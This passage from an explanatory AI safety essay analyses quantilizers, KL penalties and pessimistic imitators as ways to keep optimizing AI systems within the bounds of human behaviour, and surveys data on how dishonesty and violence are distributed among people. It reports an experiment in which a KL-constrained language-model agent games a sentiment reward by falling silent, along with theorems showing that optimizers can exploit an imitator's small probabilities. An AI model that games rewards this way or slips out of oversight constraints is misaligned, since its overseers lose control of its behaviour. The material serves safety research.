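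A reader also objected that the guarantee itself depends on the hidden cost of each action being bounded above, and someone answered that useful bounds probably don't exist. Carey's theorem instead allows a single action to have any cost, provided that the average cost of human behavior has a limit and hidden benefits have a ceiling. For example, an act with a human probability of one in a billion and a cost of one trillion units adds only 1,000 to the average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to 100,000 at most.

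But the skepticism about useful bounds is still justified, because the average is hard to know. A developer with 100 million demonstrations would have about a 90% chance of never seeing that act, and would then leave its contribution of 1,000 out of the estimate. The guarantee holds whatever the average is, but a bound of a hundred times an unknown average doesn't justify deploying a system.

### A guarantee for an imitator that is still learning

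The quantilizer's guarantee takes the trusted distribution as given. A real imitator has to learn what people do, and one early mistake can put it in situations that its demonstrators never faced. Earlier theoretical work mostly avoided this problem by assuming that the world restarts, so that a driving system, for example, gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for an imitator that starts out ignorant and learns while it acts in a world that never restarts.

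Their imitator starts with a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible actions. At every step it considers the few models that best fit the demonstrator's choices so far, and gives each action the lowest probability any of those models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model gives a driver a 70% chance of braking and a 30% chance of carrying on, and another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, carries on with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 10%.

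Cohen and colleagues tried this in a simulated travel agency, where the imitator chose types of restaurant for three fussy clients. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. In 20 runs of about 12,300 requests each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of requests.

The main theorem shows that if an event over t steps would have been unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the imitator. Because the event can be a whole sequence, the theorem covers harmful plans made of ordinary actions, which a separate cap on each step does not. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the event's probability, so the imitator may fail to do some of the good things the demonstrator would have done.

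The theorem's numbers are much weaker than this description suggests. If p is the event's probability under the demonstrator, the limit for the imitator is roughly

t²s / (log(t²s/27p))³, where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Here A is the number of possible actions and w is the initial weight on the correct model. The imitator considers more models when the setting α is smaller. The full formula also subtracts a small correction inside the outer brackets.

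In an easy case with 100 steps, two possible actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the full formula gives a limit of about 160 million for an event with a probability of one in a billion under the demonstrator. This limit rules nothing out, since no probability can exceed 1. The limit shrinks toward zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does, but so slowly that this probability would have to be around 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰ to bring the limit below 1%.

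An imitator can perform far better than these worst-case formulas imply. For the travel agency, a companion theorem caps the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help at about 10⁵⁰, if every model starts with equal weight. That sum cannot exceed the expected number of requests, and the imitator made only 487. Cohen and colleagues said they did not know whether a better proof could tighten the formulas. For now, the theorem is good evidence that a general guarantee of this kind is possible, but a developer would need tests to show that any particular imitator was safe.

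The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. One of the candidate models must describe the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic. Developers must set α well below w, although they usually don't know w. With the values above, there is up to a 1% chance that the imitator will at some point stop considering the correct model, and the theorem does not cover what happens then. The demonstrator must remain available for questions, though the imitator asks less and less often. Finally, the world and the demonstrator must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, but people who know they are dealing with a machine may respond differently.

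Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem protects only against what is unlikely for the chosen demonstrator. In the contractor example, fabricated reports make up 10% of the filtered collection. We would expect an imitator of that collection to fabricate data, and the theorem would not prevent this. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a more common safeguard, a KL penalty toward an ordinary learned imitator, can also fail.

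### A one-in-a-million act over a billion uses

Whether a cap on the ratio is low enough depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose people commit some harmful act on one occasion in a million. Over a billion uses, a faithful imitator commits it about 1,000 times. A filter with q = 0.01 can raise the probability to one in 10,000, so the filtered imitator may commit the act up to about 100,000 times. A user who tries the filtered system once still has at least a 99.99% chance of not seeing the act.

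Repeating the calculation for rarer acts shows when the filter most affects whether an act happens at all. The table assumes that uses are independent and that the filter has its largest possible effect.

| Human probability of the act | Expected number before the filter | Chance of at least one | Expected number after the filter | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 100,000 | nearly 100% |
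| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

If developers guaranteed only that the imitator stays within the human support, every row would permit a billion occurrences.

For a harm that people can repair, such as a wrong refund, the expected number of harmful acts is usually the right measure. By that measure, a faithful imitator does no worse than people would over the same billion occasions. But society may not be prepared for the thousand acts expected over a billion occasions if people used to face the situation only a million times and the one resulting act was easy to deal with.

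If a harm is irreversible, the chance that it happens even once matters more. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion uses after the filter, the human probability must be no more than about one in 10 trillion. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching people, because 95% confidence would require observing about 30 trillion occasions without a single occurrence, or 3,750 for every person alive. A developer who needs that much assurance has to get it from something other than human frequencies, such as limits on what the system can do.

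## What if the imitator has learned the limits of human behavior wrongly?

The quantilizer and the KL penalty keep a system close to a trusted distribution. Ideally that would be the distribution of human behavior, but nobody has a record of what people would do in every situation. Developers instead use an imitator trained on a sample of human behavior, so the imitator's probabilities set the limit. If the imitator gives some probability to an act that people never commit, the final system can commit it without breaking the limit.

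Cohen and colleagues analyzed this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The title paraphrases the rule a KL penalty is meant to enforce, and they showed that the penalty can fail to enforce it when "I" refers to a learned model of a person.

### Close to the imitator, infinitely far from the human

Their simplest example has only two outcomes. Suppose, for instance, that a trusted administrator never deletes the company's database. An imitator of the administrator gives deletion a probability of 0.5%, and a system fine-tuned from the imitator also deletes the database 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the system from the imitator is zero, because they behave identically. The divergence of the administrator from the imitator is only 0.005 nats. But the divergence of the system from the administrator is infinite, because calculating it means dividing 0.005 by zero.

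Developers can keep the first two divergences small, but only the third shows whether the system has stayed within human limits. Optimization can also raise the probability of deleting the database above the imitator's 0.5%. If the imitator gives an act a probability of p, making the act certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the imitator, so a system with a KL limit of 5.3 nats could delete the database every time.

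Ordinary training does little to remove such errors, because the training penalty is averaged over what the demonstrators did. Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to an act that nobody commits. Over a million recorded actions, this error adds only about one nat to the imitator's total penalty, but an optimizer could make the act certain with a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator.

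A cap on the probability ratio has the same weakness, because the imitator's own ratio to humans has no cap.

KL divergence is still a better measure than some alternatives, such as total variation distance. If the trusted distribution were exactly human, any finite KL limit would exclude acts with a human probability of zero. Total variation distance measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so a 1% limit on it would let a system spend 1% of its actions on something no human ever does. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a total variation limit, even with a perfect imitator, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the expected score.

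### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple acts

The imitator in their theory is Bayesian. It starts with many candidate models of the demonstrator, gives each a weight, and raises the weights of the candidates that predict the records well. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

Suppose one candidate describes an accountant who always pays the bills, and another describes one who pays them until the first power cut and then empties the account. If the records contain no power cut, both candidates fit them equally well, however many records there are, so only the candidates' starting weights can distinguish them.

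Cohen and colleagues used Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats every computer program as a candidate and halves its starting weight for each extra bit of length. If the power-cut rule takes 20 extra bits, the second candidate has about one-millionth the weight of the first. This weight matters only when the power goes out, and the imitator must then give emptying the account a probability of roughly one in a million. An act that took 100 extra bits to describe could have a probability as low as about one in 10³⁰, so the imitator can give simple acts much more probability than complicated ones.

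A simple rule can produce elaborate behavior. A program that searches for winning chess moves is much shorter than a list of the right move in every position. Similarly, "do whatever scores highest" may be a short program even if the plan it finds is long and ingenious.

### What it costs to switch to a high-scoring policy

The paper's first theorem puts an upper limit on the KL cost of using that room. Take any event that has just happened for the first time, and any target score below the best achievable. The theorem states that some policy beats the target while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its run, stays below a limit. The limit depends on the lengths of four pieces of program:

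- one that computes the score
- one that recognizes the event
- one that computes a number used to set the target, namely the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far
- a fixed piece of code for searching through plans and updating probabilities

The proof takes every candidate model of the demonstrator and adds an instruction to switch to the high-scoring policy once the event occurs. If the instruction takes 30 bits, each altered candidate has at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight. The two versions have made identical predictions so far, so the data cannot change that ratio. At least 2⁻³⁰ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts the switch, and a system that makes the switch incurs a penalty of at most 30 bits, or 21 nats.

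The limit doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators are or on how long the system runs afterward. Suppose the four pieces total 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text. The switch then uses at most 693 nats. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0007 nats per action, so a per-action budget that looks strict could still permit the switch.

More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that the passage of time keeps producing new events that are easy to describe, such as "the trillionth action." An optimizer could imitate people until that action, adding almost no KL divergence, and use its KL allowance afterward.

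The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. The result is alarming only if achieving a near-maximal score is harmful, for example because the surest way to get one is to take control of the scoring. Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute exactly, so experiments are needed to determine whether real language models similarly allow simple, inhuman behavior.

### A teacher who stopped talking

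Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that had learned only to predict text. The unmodified model played a student. The teacher was an agent that started with the same model's probabilities and learned to adjust them. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

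The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a setting that worked. A small penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a large one kept it from learning at all. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had earned much less reward than in the others.

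The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silence led to a high total reward because empty exchanges were short, so more of them fit in a conversation. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 50 tokens and gets a reward of 0.9, while an empty one takes eight tokens and gets 0.5. A conversation has room for five friendly exchanges, with a total reward of 4.5, or 32 empty ones, with a total of 16.

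Most of the KL divergence came at the start. After a few empty turns, the base model predicted more of them, so the agent could continue with little further divergence. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget trying to force the student into silence and had moderate success, but could not do so reliably.

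Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair.

| Teachers compared | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

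They also retrained the agents on longer conversations with the same total KL budget, which lowered the average KL divergence per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. A low average per token therefore gives little reassurance if the total is large enough to allow a permanent change in behavior.

### Would people have done the same?

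The experiment matters for human limits only if the silent teacher is further from people than from Mixtral, as Cohen and colleagues argued it is. If a system always does something that people do once in N conversations, its KL divergence from people is log N, so a divergence of 10 nats means N is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They found it implausible that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said things like "I didn't want to bother you." The agent would then be more than 10 nats from the humans who produced the training data, even though it was within 10 nats of the base model.

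This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted how often such conversations occur. The figure of 22,000 also assumes that the agent always falls silent. If it fell silent in only half its conversations, it could be within 10 nats of people even if people fell silent only once in about two billion conversations. The argument is therefore weaker for the 10-nat agent, which was only moderately successful. The 20-nat agent was more consistent, but the corresponding N for 20 nats is 485 million. Web text may also include worksheets with a blank line after each speaker's name, although a worksheet is unlikely to begin halfway through a real conversation.

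Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested one step of their theory, the claim that policies are simple because they nearly maximize reward. Silence is probably the best strategy in this game, but it would be a simple policy whatever the reward was. Mixtral isn't an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event or do anything dangerous. The experiment does show that a modest KL budget can allow a lasting change to simple, unhelpful behavior.

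### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Their remedy keeps the KL limit but replaces the imitator with the pessimistic one that Cohen and colleagues tried in the simulated travel agency. This imitator gives each action its lowest plausible probability and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help.

If two models of the administrator are equally plausible, and one gives deletion a probability of 1% while the other gives it zero, a Bayesian imitator averages them and gets 0.5%, which an optimizer can exploit. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum, which is zero, so no finite KL budget allows deletion. The switching programs from the proof can't make an action more likely for this imitator, because adding another candidate model never raises the minimum.

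The imitator ranks models by weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 9.9% and 0.1% and an α of 1%, it keeps the first three and drops the fourth.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among those it keeps, the lowest probability can't exceed the true one. Write P(b) for the final system's probability of behavior b, L(b) for the lowest plausible probability, and H(b) for the human probability. Since L(b) ≤ H(b),

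P(b)/L(b) ≥ P(b)/H(b).

For any act, the ratio of the system's probability to the pessimistic imitator's is at least as large as its ratio to the human's, so the KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as the divergence from the human. A system that stays within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within 10 nats of the human. This restores the bound on support, because if the human's probability for an act is zero, the lowest plausible probability is zero too. A cap on the ratio to the pessimistic imitator also caps the ratio to the human.

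The remedy bounds the system relative to the human demonstrator, but it does not make the system's behavior typical. With a budget of 10 nats, the system could still always do something that the demonstrator does only once in 22,000 occasions.

Cohen and colleagues sum up the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do," by which they mean avoiding what "I might never do." The "might" expresses uncertainty about the human. An ordinary Bayesian imitator excludes only what it is certain the person would never do, while the pessimistic one excludes anything that, for all it can tell, the person would never do. The pessimistic imitator can still do things the person does only sometimes. If a driver carries on through an amber light 30% of the time, the imitator may do so too, provided every plausible model gives that action a reasonable probability.

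### What caution costs

The system must sometimes ask a person for help or refuse to act, and small disagreements between the models add up over a long task. If these disagreements leave 1% of the probability unassigned at each word, the imitator will almost never write 1,000 words without asking for help. In the worst case, every possible action is given zero probability by at least one model, and the system can do nothing by itself. A designer can discourage needless refusals by giving interrupted tasks a score of zero.

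The larger problem is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggested that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but they were reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless someone could show that it covered all the important possibilities. If ten models learned the same mistake about silent teachers, taking the minimum of their probabilities would not remove it. A neural version would also rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, because softmax rarely outputs zero, so its protection would depend on the budget.

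The remedy also limits useful novelty. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that if we can predict which outcomes deserve reward in a new situation, we can probably also predict normal behavior there. Another replied that we can judge what deserves reward in more situations than we can predict behavior. A person could confidently reward an AI system for curing malaria even if its methods included steps that no person would take, and a system that avoids all such steps may never find the cure.

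This is a strong objection to the remedy as a way to get superhuman results, and Cohen and colleagues accept part of it. They expect their approach to allow decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best possible performance. The objection is weaker as a defense of ordinary KL penalties. People can easily judge the outcome when they can check that the malaria is gone, but the danger in the theorem comes from scores that a system can raise without doing what people wanted.

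Another suggestion was to penalize summaries of a text as well as its tokens, since a silent teacher looks stranger in summary than word by word. This would help only if the extra penalty used a separate model that more accurately captured what human conversations look like in summary. Summarizing text never increases its KL divergence from the same imitator, so a limit on the total KL divergence of the whole text already limits that of its summaries.

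### Attempts since 2025

No one has yet built a faithful approximation of the pessimistic imitator for language models, but several later methods use related ideas. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several models, an unknown subset of which is safe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of them all, where s is the assumed number of safe models. With three models and s = 2, it always accepts an output to which each model assigns 10%. If two models assign an output 1% and the third assigns it 40%, the algorithm accepts it only about 7% of the time.

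After R rejections, the algorithm abstains. Kalai and colleagues proved that its chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. They tested it on image generation, where one of three sources secretly encoded a card number in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4.

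The two safe sources in that test were the same model, so they agreed completely. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between separately trained language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, which would make the algorithm abstain almost every time. The guarantee also compares the output with other models, not with people, so it doesn't protect against errors that the safe models share.

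Other researchers study when an agent should ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) presents an agent that consults a mentor in situations unlike any it has met. Under standard assumptions for this kind of learning, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from a reward-maximizing agent instead of an imitator. The agent's real rewards run from 0 to 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, trying anything new could lose it far more than it could gain. It gives control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover.

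The method benefits from the same open-mindedness that caused trouble in the earlier theorem. A Bayesian agent can't rule out the simple hypothesis that some unprecedented event will lead to permanent disaster, so it becomes cautious when such an event occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that with a large enough L, only a mentor, and never the agent's own optimizing part, can be the first to cause a given simple event. This is again mainly a guarantee about support, because once mentors have set enough precedents, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating the act.

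The agent isn't computable, and no experiment has yet tested the trade-off between safety and performance. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may also avoid achievements beyond its mentors' abilities. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

Some developers have good reasons to do the opposite and widen an imitator's range of actions when they are uncertain about the demonstrator. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. Suppose a demonstrator faced a situation nine times and always chose the same one of four actions. Plain behavioral cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. The Bayesian average in the paper's theory gives it 77% and each of the three unseen actions 8%. The paper's method mixes some of this average into the imitator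 so that later reinforcement learning has more actions to try.

For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues approximate this by training an ensemble and adding more noise to the demonstrated actions where its members disagree. In a simulated lifting task, this raised the success rate from 59% to 74% when the robot chose among several sampled actions using a value estimate learned from 1,000 practice attempts. Unusual actions do no harm in a simulator, so the extra range is useful there. The pessimistic imitator would instead stop and ask when it found such disagreement.

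## Are people in the tails less trustworthy than typical people?

The examples so far have used invented rates of misconduct. In real data, a small minority of people tells most lies and commits most violent crimes, so people in the tail for misconduct behave far worse than typical people. People in the tail for success or ability are a different group, and the available evidence suggests they behave only slightly worse than everyone else, or somewhat better. Typical people can also do serious harm in positions that few of them ever occupy.

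### A few people tell most of the lies

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, surveyed 1,000 American adults online and weighted the sample to match the census. Participants reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, including small lies and lies told to protect others. The average was 1.65, which fits the popular claim that people lie once or twice a day, but 59.9% reported no lies. Half of all the lies came from 5.3% of the participants, who told almost 16 each, and the top 1% told 22.7% of all the lies.

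About three-quarters of the participants told fewer lies than the average. An imitator that matches human frequencies reproduces the prolific liars too, so it lies at the average rate, which is more often than about three-quarters of the people it imitates.

Surveys in several other countries have found the same pattern. *A Few Prolific Liars* (Serota and Levine, 2014) reanalyzed answers from 2,980 British adults, who reported white lies and big lies separately. The 9.7% who told at least five lies a day told about 43% of all the lies. They told 5.5 times as many white lies as other people and 19 times as many big ones. *A few prolific liars in Japan* (Daiku, Serota and Levine, 2021) found that 11.1% of 305 Japanese students told 59.3% of the lies. But 96.4% of the students had told at least one lie in the past month, so very few could be distinguished by whether they lied at all.

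Serota and Levine considered prolific liars a separate population. If everyone lied at random at the same average rate, the number of lies per person would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In the British data the variance was about six times the mean. Serota and Levine removed the biggest liars until the variance matched the mean, which left the people who told four lies a day or fewer. But that procedure will find a dividing line in almost any distribution with a long tail, so it doesn't show that prolific liars are a distinct kind of person. The line also depends on the reference population, since the same method counts someone who tells three lies a day as a prolific liar among Americans but not among Britons.

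A survey of one day can't distinguish a habitual liar from an honest person having a bad day. Researchers therefore had about 630 people keep diaries for 91 days, as HealthDay reported. Three-quarters of them consistently told zero to two lies a day. About 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% averaged more than 15. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation, and good and bad days accounted for the rest. A filter that happened to favor dishonest days would therefore pick up many ordinary people at their worst, not just the habitual liars that a filter favoring dishonest people would pick up.

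All of these figures are self-reported, and frequent liars may be the least reliable respondents. Serota and Levine cite a Dutch study in which people who reported more lies also claimed higher rolls of a die that nobody else could see (a correlation of 0.39). *From vulnerability to duplicity* (2025) reports a much weaker correlation (0.15) between self-reported big lies and cheating on an anagram task. People who lie a lot in daily life are therefore only somewhat more likely to cheat on a test.

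### Violent crime and the most violent 1%

Court records avoid the problem of self-reports. In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) linked national registers for 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. They counted convictions from 1973 to 2004 for crimes such as assault, robbery, arson, threats and homicide, but not sexual offenses.

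Only 3.9% of these people had any violent conviction. The 1.0% with three or more accounted for 63.2% of the 234,383 convictions, and the 0.12% (2,812 people) with at least 11 accounted for 19.8%. One person had 80. These figures count convictions rather than crimes. If the police watch known offenders more closely, the figures will overstate how concentrated violent crime is.

The same people were also in the tail for other offenses. Of those with 11 or more violent convictions, 92.7% also had a conviction for theft. Falk and colleagues matched violent offenders by age and sex to people without violent convictions, and 8.9% of this comparison group had a theft conviction.

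From such figures one can calculate the harm that a badly chosen filter could do. If a fraction q of people commits a share S of all the acts of some kind, their average rate is

S/q

times the rate in the whole population. An imitator trained only on those people would learn that higher rate.

| Conduct | Worst group, as a share of people | Their share of the acts | Rate relative to the average |
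|---|---|---|---|
| All lies, United States | 5.3% | 50% | about 9 times |
| All lies, United States | 1% | 22.7% | about 23 times |
| Big lies, Britain | about 10% | about 68% | about 7 times |
| All lies, Japanese students | 11.1% | 59.3% | about 5 times |
| Violent convictions, Sweden | 1.0% | 63.2% | about 60 times |
| Violent convictions, Sweden | 0.12% | 19.8% | about 170 times |

A filter that keeps 1% of people can raise the average rate of a behavior by at most a factor of 100. Keeping the 1% who lie most would raise the rate of lying by a factor of about 23, because typical people already tell many of the lies. Keeping the most violent 1% would raise the rate of violence by a factor much closer to 100. An imitator of the single most violent person in the Swedish data would have about 800 times the average rate, and it would still count as human-bounded under the support reading.

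Because violent convictions are so unequally distributed, a developer who filtered out the right 1% of Swedes would eliminate 63% of them and lose very little else. But it is hard to know whom to remove. About 40% of the convictions were the offender's first, so those would remain even if the developer dropped everyone as soon as they were convicted once.

### The apocalyptic residual

Some acts are so rare that records can't show how many people would commit them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. His main example is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He argues that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, or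 as part of an extortion plot.

Bostrom assumes that a randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to destroy civilization. He gives no estimate, but if the chance were one in a million, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. They are not purely hypothetical, since the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. On this argument, civilization has survived because very few of them have had the means to destroy it.

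Bostrom also claims more generally that for any action, however imprudent or immoral, some fraction of people would choose it. If he is right, a rule that permits whatever some human might do can exclude an act only because no human is able to do it, not because it is immoral. That protection disappears if the imitator has skills that destructive people usually lack, and the support reading allows an imitator to combine one person's skill with another's motives.

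With a cap on the probability ratio, the imitator would act like such people only rarely, but perhaps still too often for a system that runs in millions of copies.

In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalization and deprogramming. Bostrom expects changing people's motives to give only limited protection. In the example above, halving the residual would leave 4,000 people, and a few hundred would be enough to devastate civilization. Similarly, removing most such people from the training data may not be enough.

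### Malevolent leaders

A few destructive people did acquire the means. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point to Hitler, Mao and Stalin, and describe such people in terms of four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, which involves manipulating others and pursuing power or wealth with no regard for morality
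- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy, a mixture of boldness, impulsiveness and callousness
- sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's pain

People have these traits to different degrees. Many flatter their superiors or enjoy a rival's small misfortunes, but very few would kill their friends to stay in power. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of having at least some of the four traits to an extreme degree.

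Their argument that leaders' personalities matter is plausible but hard to test. They compare the three dictators with rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who also rose within fairly autocratic systems but enacted relatively beneficial policies. They admit that historians may look harder for bad traits in leaders who did great harm, and that extremist ideology or political instability may explain more than personality does. They also call the evidence "fairly weak" for several of their proposed links, such as the one between malevolent leaders and international conflict.

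Althaus and Baumann point out that psychiatrists usually diagnose malevolent people only after a crime or a personal crisis, which is why much of the research on psychopathy uses prisoners. A malevolent person with good self-control may never be arrested and can easily lie on a questionnaire. A developer who filtered out everyone with a record of misconduct would catch many of the repeat offenders in the Swedish data but might miss the people Althaus and Baumann consider most dangerous.

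Althaus and Baumann also suggest that people with malevolent traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. If so, keeping only successful demonstrators would tend to keep the malevolent ones too. Examples of dictators can't show whether malevolent people are overrepresented among leaders, because they include only leaders who did great harm.

### Is the tail for success also a tail for vice?

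In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 independent samples to test whether people with psychopathic tendencies become leaders more often and whether they lead well. These tendencies had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative correlation with effectiveness, and a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, in which a leader inspires and supports staff. They concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown." Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was no evidence that every executive suite is filled with psychopaths.

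The results differed by gender. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective in the role, whereas women with these tendencies were no more likely to become leaders and were less effective. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms wrote that leaders with moderate psychopathic tendencies may be the most effective, perhaps because bold people can make decisions when others are afraid. They also thought that organizations were failing to screen out dangerous men.

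*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports how psychopathic traits correlated with three kinds of success in a community survey of 3,387 people. The correlation was 0.13 with the number of leadership positions a person had held, −0.06 with income and −0.23 with education.

Even small correlations can matter in the tails. Suppose a developer keeps only the top 5% of people on one of these measures. The last column shows what share of those kept would come from the most psychopathic 1% of the original group, compared with 1% before filtering. This assumes that the measure and the trait jointly follow a normal distribution.

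| Measure used for filtering | Correlation with psychopathic traits | Share of the most psychopathic 1% after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −0.23 | 0.2% |
| Income | −0.06 | 0.7% |
| Leadership positions held | 0.13 | 1.9% |
| Largest increase that a 5% filter allows | | 20% |

Filtering for leadership roughly doubles the share of highly psychopathic people, far less than the twentyfold increase possible in the worst case. Filtering for education cuts their share by about four-fifths. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real distributions may have heavier tails than a bell curve and people at the very top of large organizations are too rare to affect such a survey much.

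Of the parts of psychopathy, fearless dominance, a form of social boldness, correlated most with leadership (0.15), followed by impulsive self-centeredness (0.09) and coldheartedness (0.05). Much of the small link between psychopathic traits and leadership may therefore come from social boldness, which is fairly harmless by itself.

Other evidence on leaders is mixed. In the British survey, 11.9% of managers and supervisors were prolific liars, against 7.9% of workers, although the association is tiny by the usual measure (φ = 0.053). Employers do catch some liars, since 13.1% of the prolific liars said they had lost a job for lying, compared with 1.5% of other people. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* (Conard, 2020) found that leaders were less Machiavellian and more agreeable than other people. Once Conard controlled for the overlap between traits, only extraversion,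 openness and dominance predicted who became a leader.

People who do their jobs well seem to have slightly better character. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples, with 43,907 people in total, to study the Dark Triad, which is the Dark Tetrad without sadism. People higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy consistently performed worse at work. A filter that accurately measured job performance should therefore remove a few more of these people than it keeps. This may not hold when someone can cheat to raise the measured score.

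Intelligence has little to do with malevolence. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, except for a small negative correlation with "Factor 2" psychopathy, the impulsive and angry side of the trait. Althaus and Baumann think that people who are cruel and manipulative but not impulsive are probably the most dangerous. Selecting for intelligence would leave this group about as common as before, while slightly reducing the share of impulsive people.

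Intelligence favors cooperation in some situations. The economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had groups play repeated games in which each player could gain immediately by betraying a partner but would lose later. Groups with higher intelligence scores cooperated much more in the long run. This may be only because the players understood their own long-term interests, and it is little evidence of how they would act if they could betray someone once and never meet them again.

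This evidence gives developers who select for skill no strong reason to expect an imitator with unusually bad character, but it doesn't rule one out. Most of these studies compare people across the whole range of a trait, so they provide little evidence about the top 1 in 10,000 people, and a very strict filter might keep only those people.

### How ordinary people cheat

If a developer removed every prolific liar, violent offender and would-be dictator from the data, the remaining people would still be dishonest in some circumstances. Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes an experiment in which participants were supposed to roll a die on a website and report the result. Only about 40% were fully honest. Some rolled once and lied about the number, while others kept rolling until they got a number they liked. About 15% never visited the site and made up a result.

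These figures are compatible with the American survey, in which 60% of people told no lies all day, because people mostly lie when the truth is inconvenient, and on most days it isn't. Being paid for a number that nobody checks gives people an opportunity to gain by lying. *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*, a review of this research, describes most people as lying "just a little bit" when they have such an opportunity, so that they can still pass for good people.

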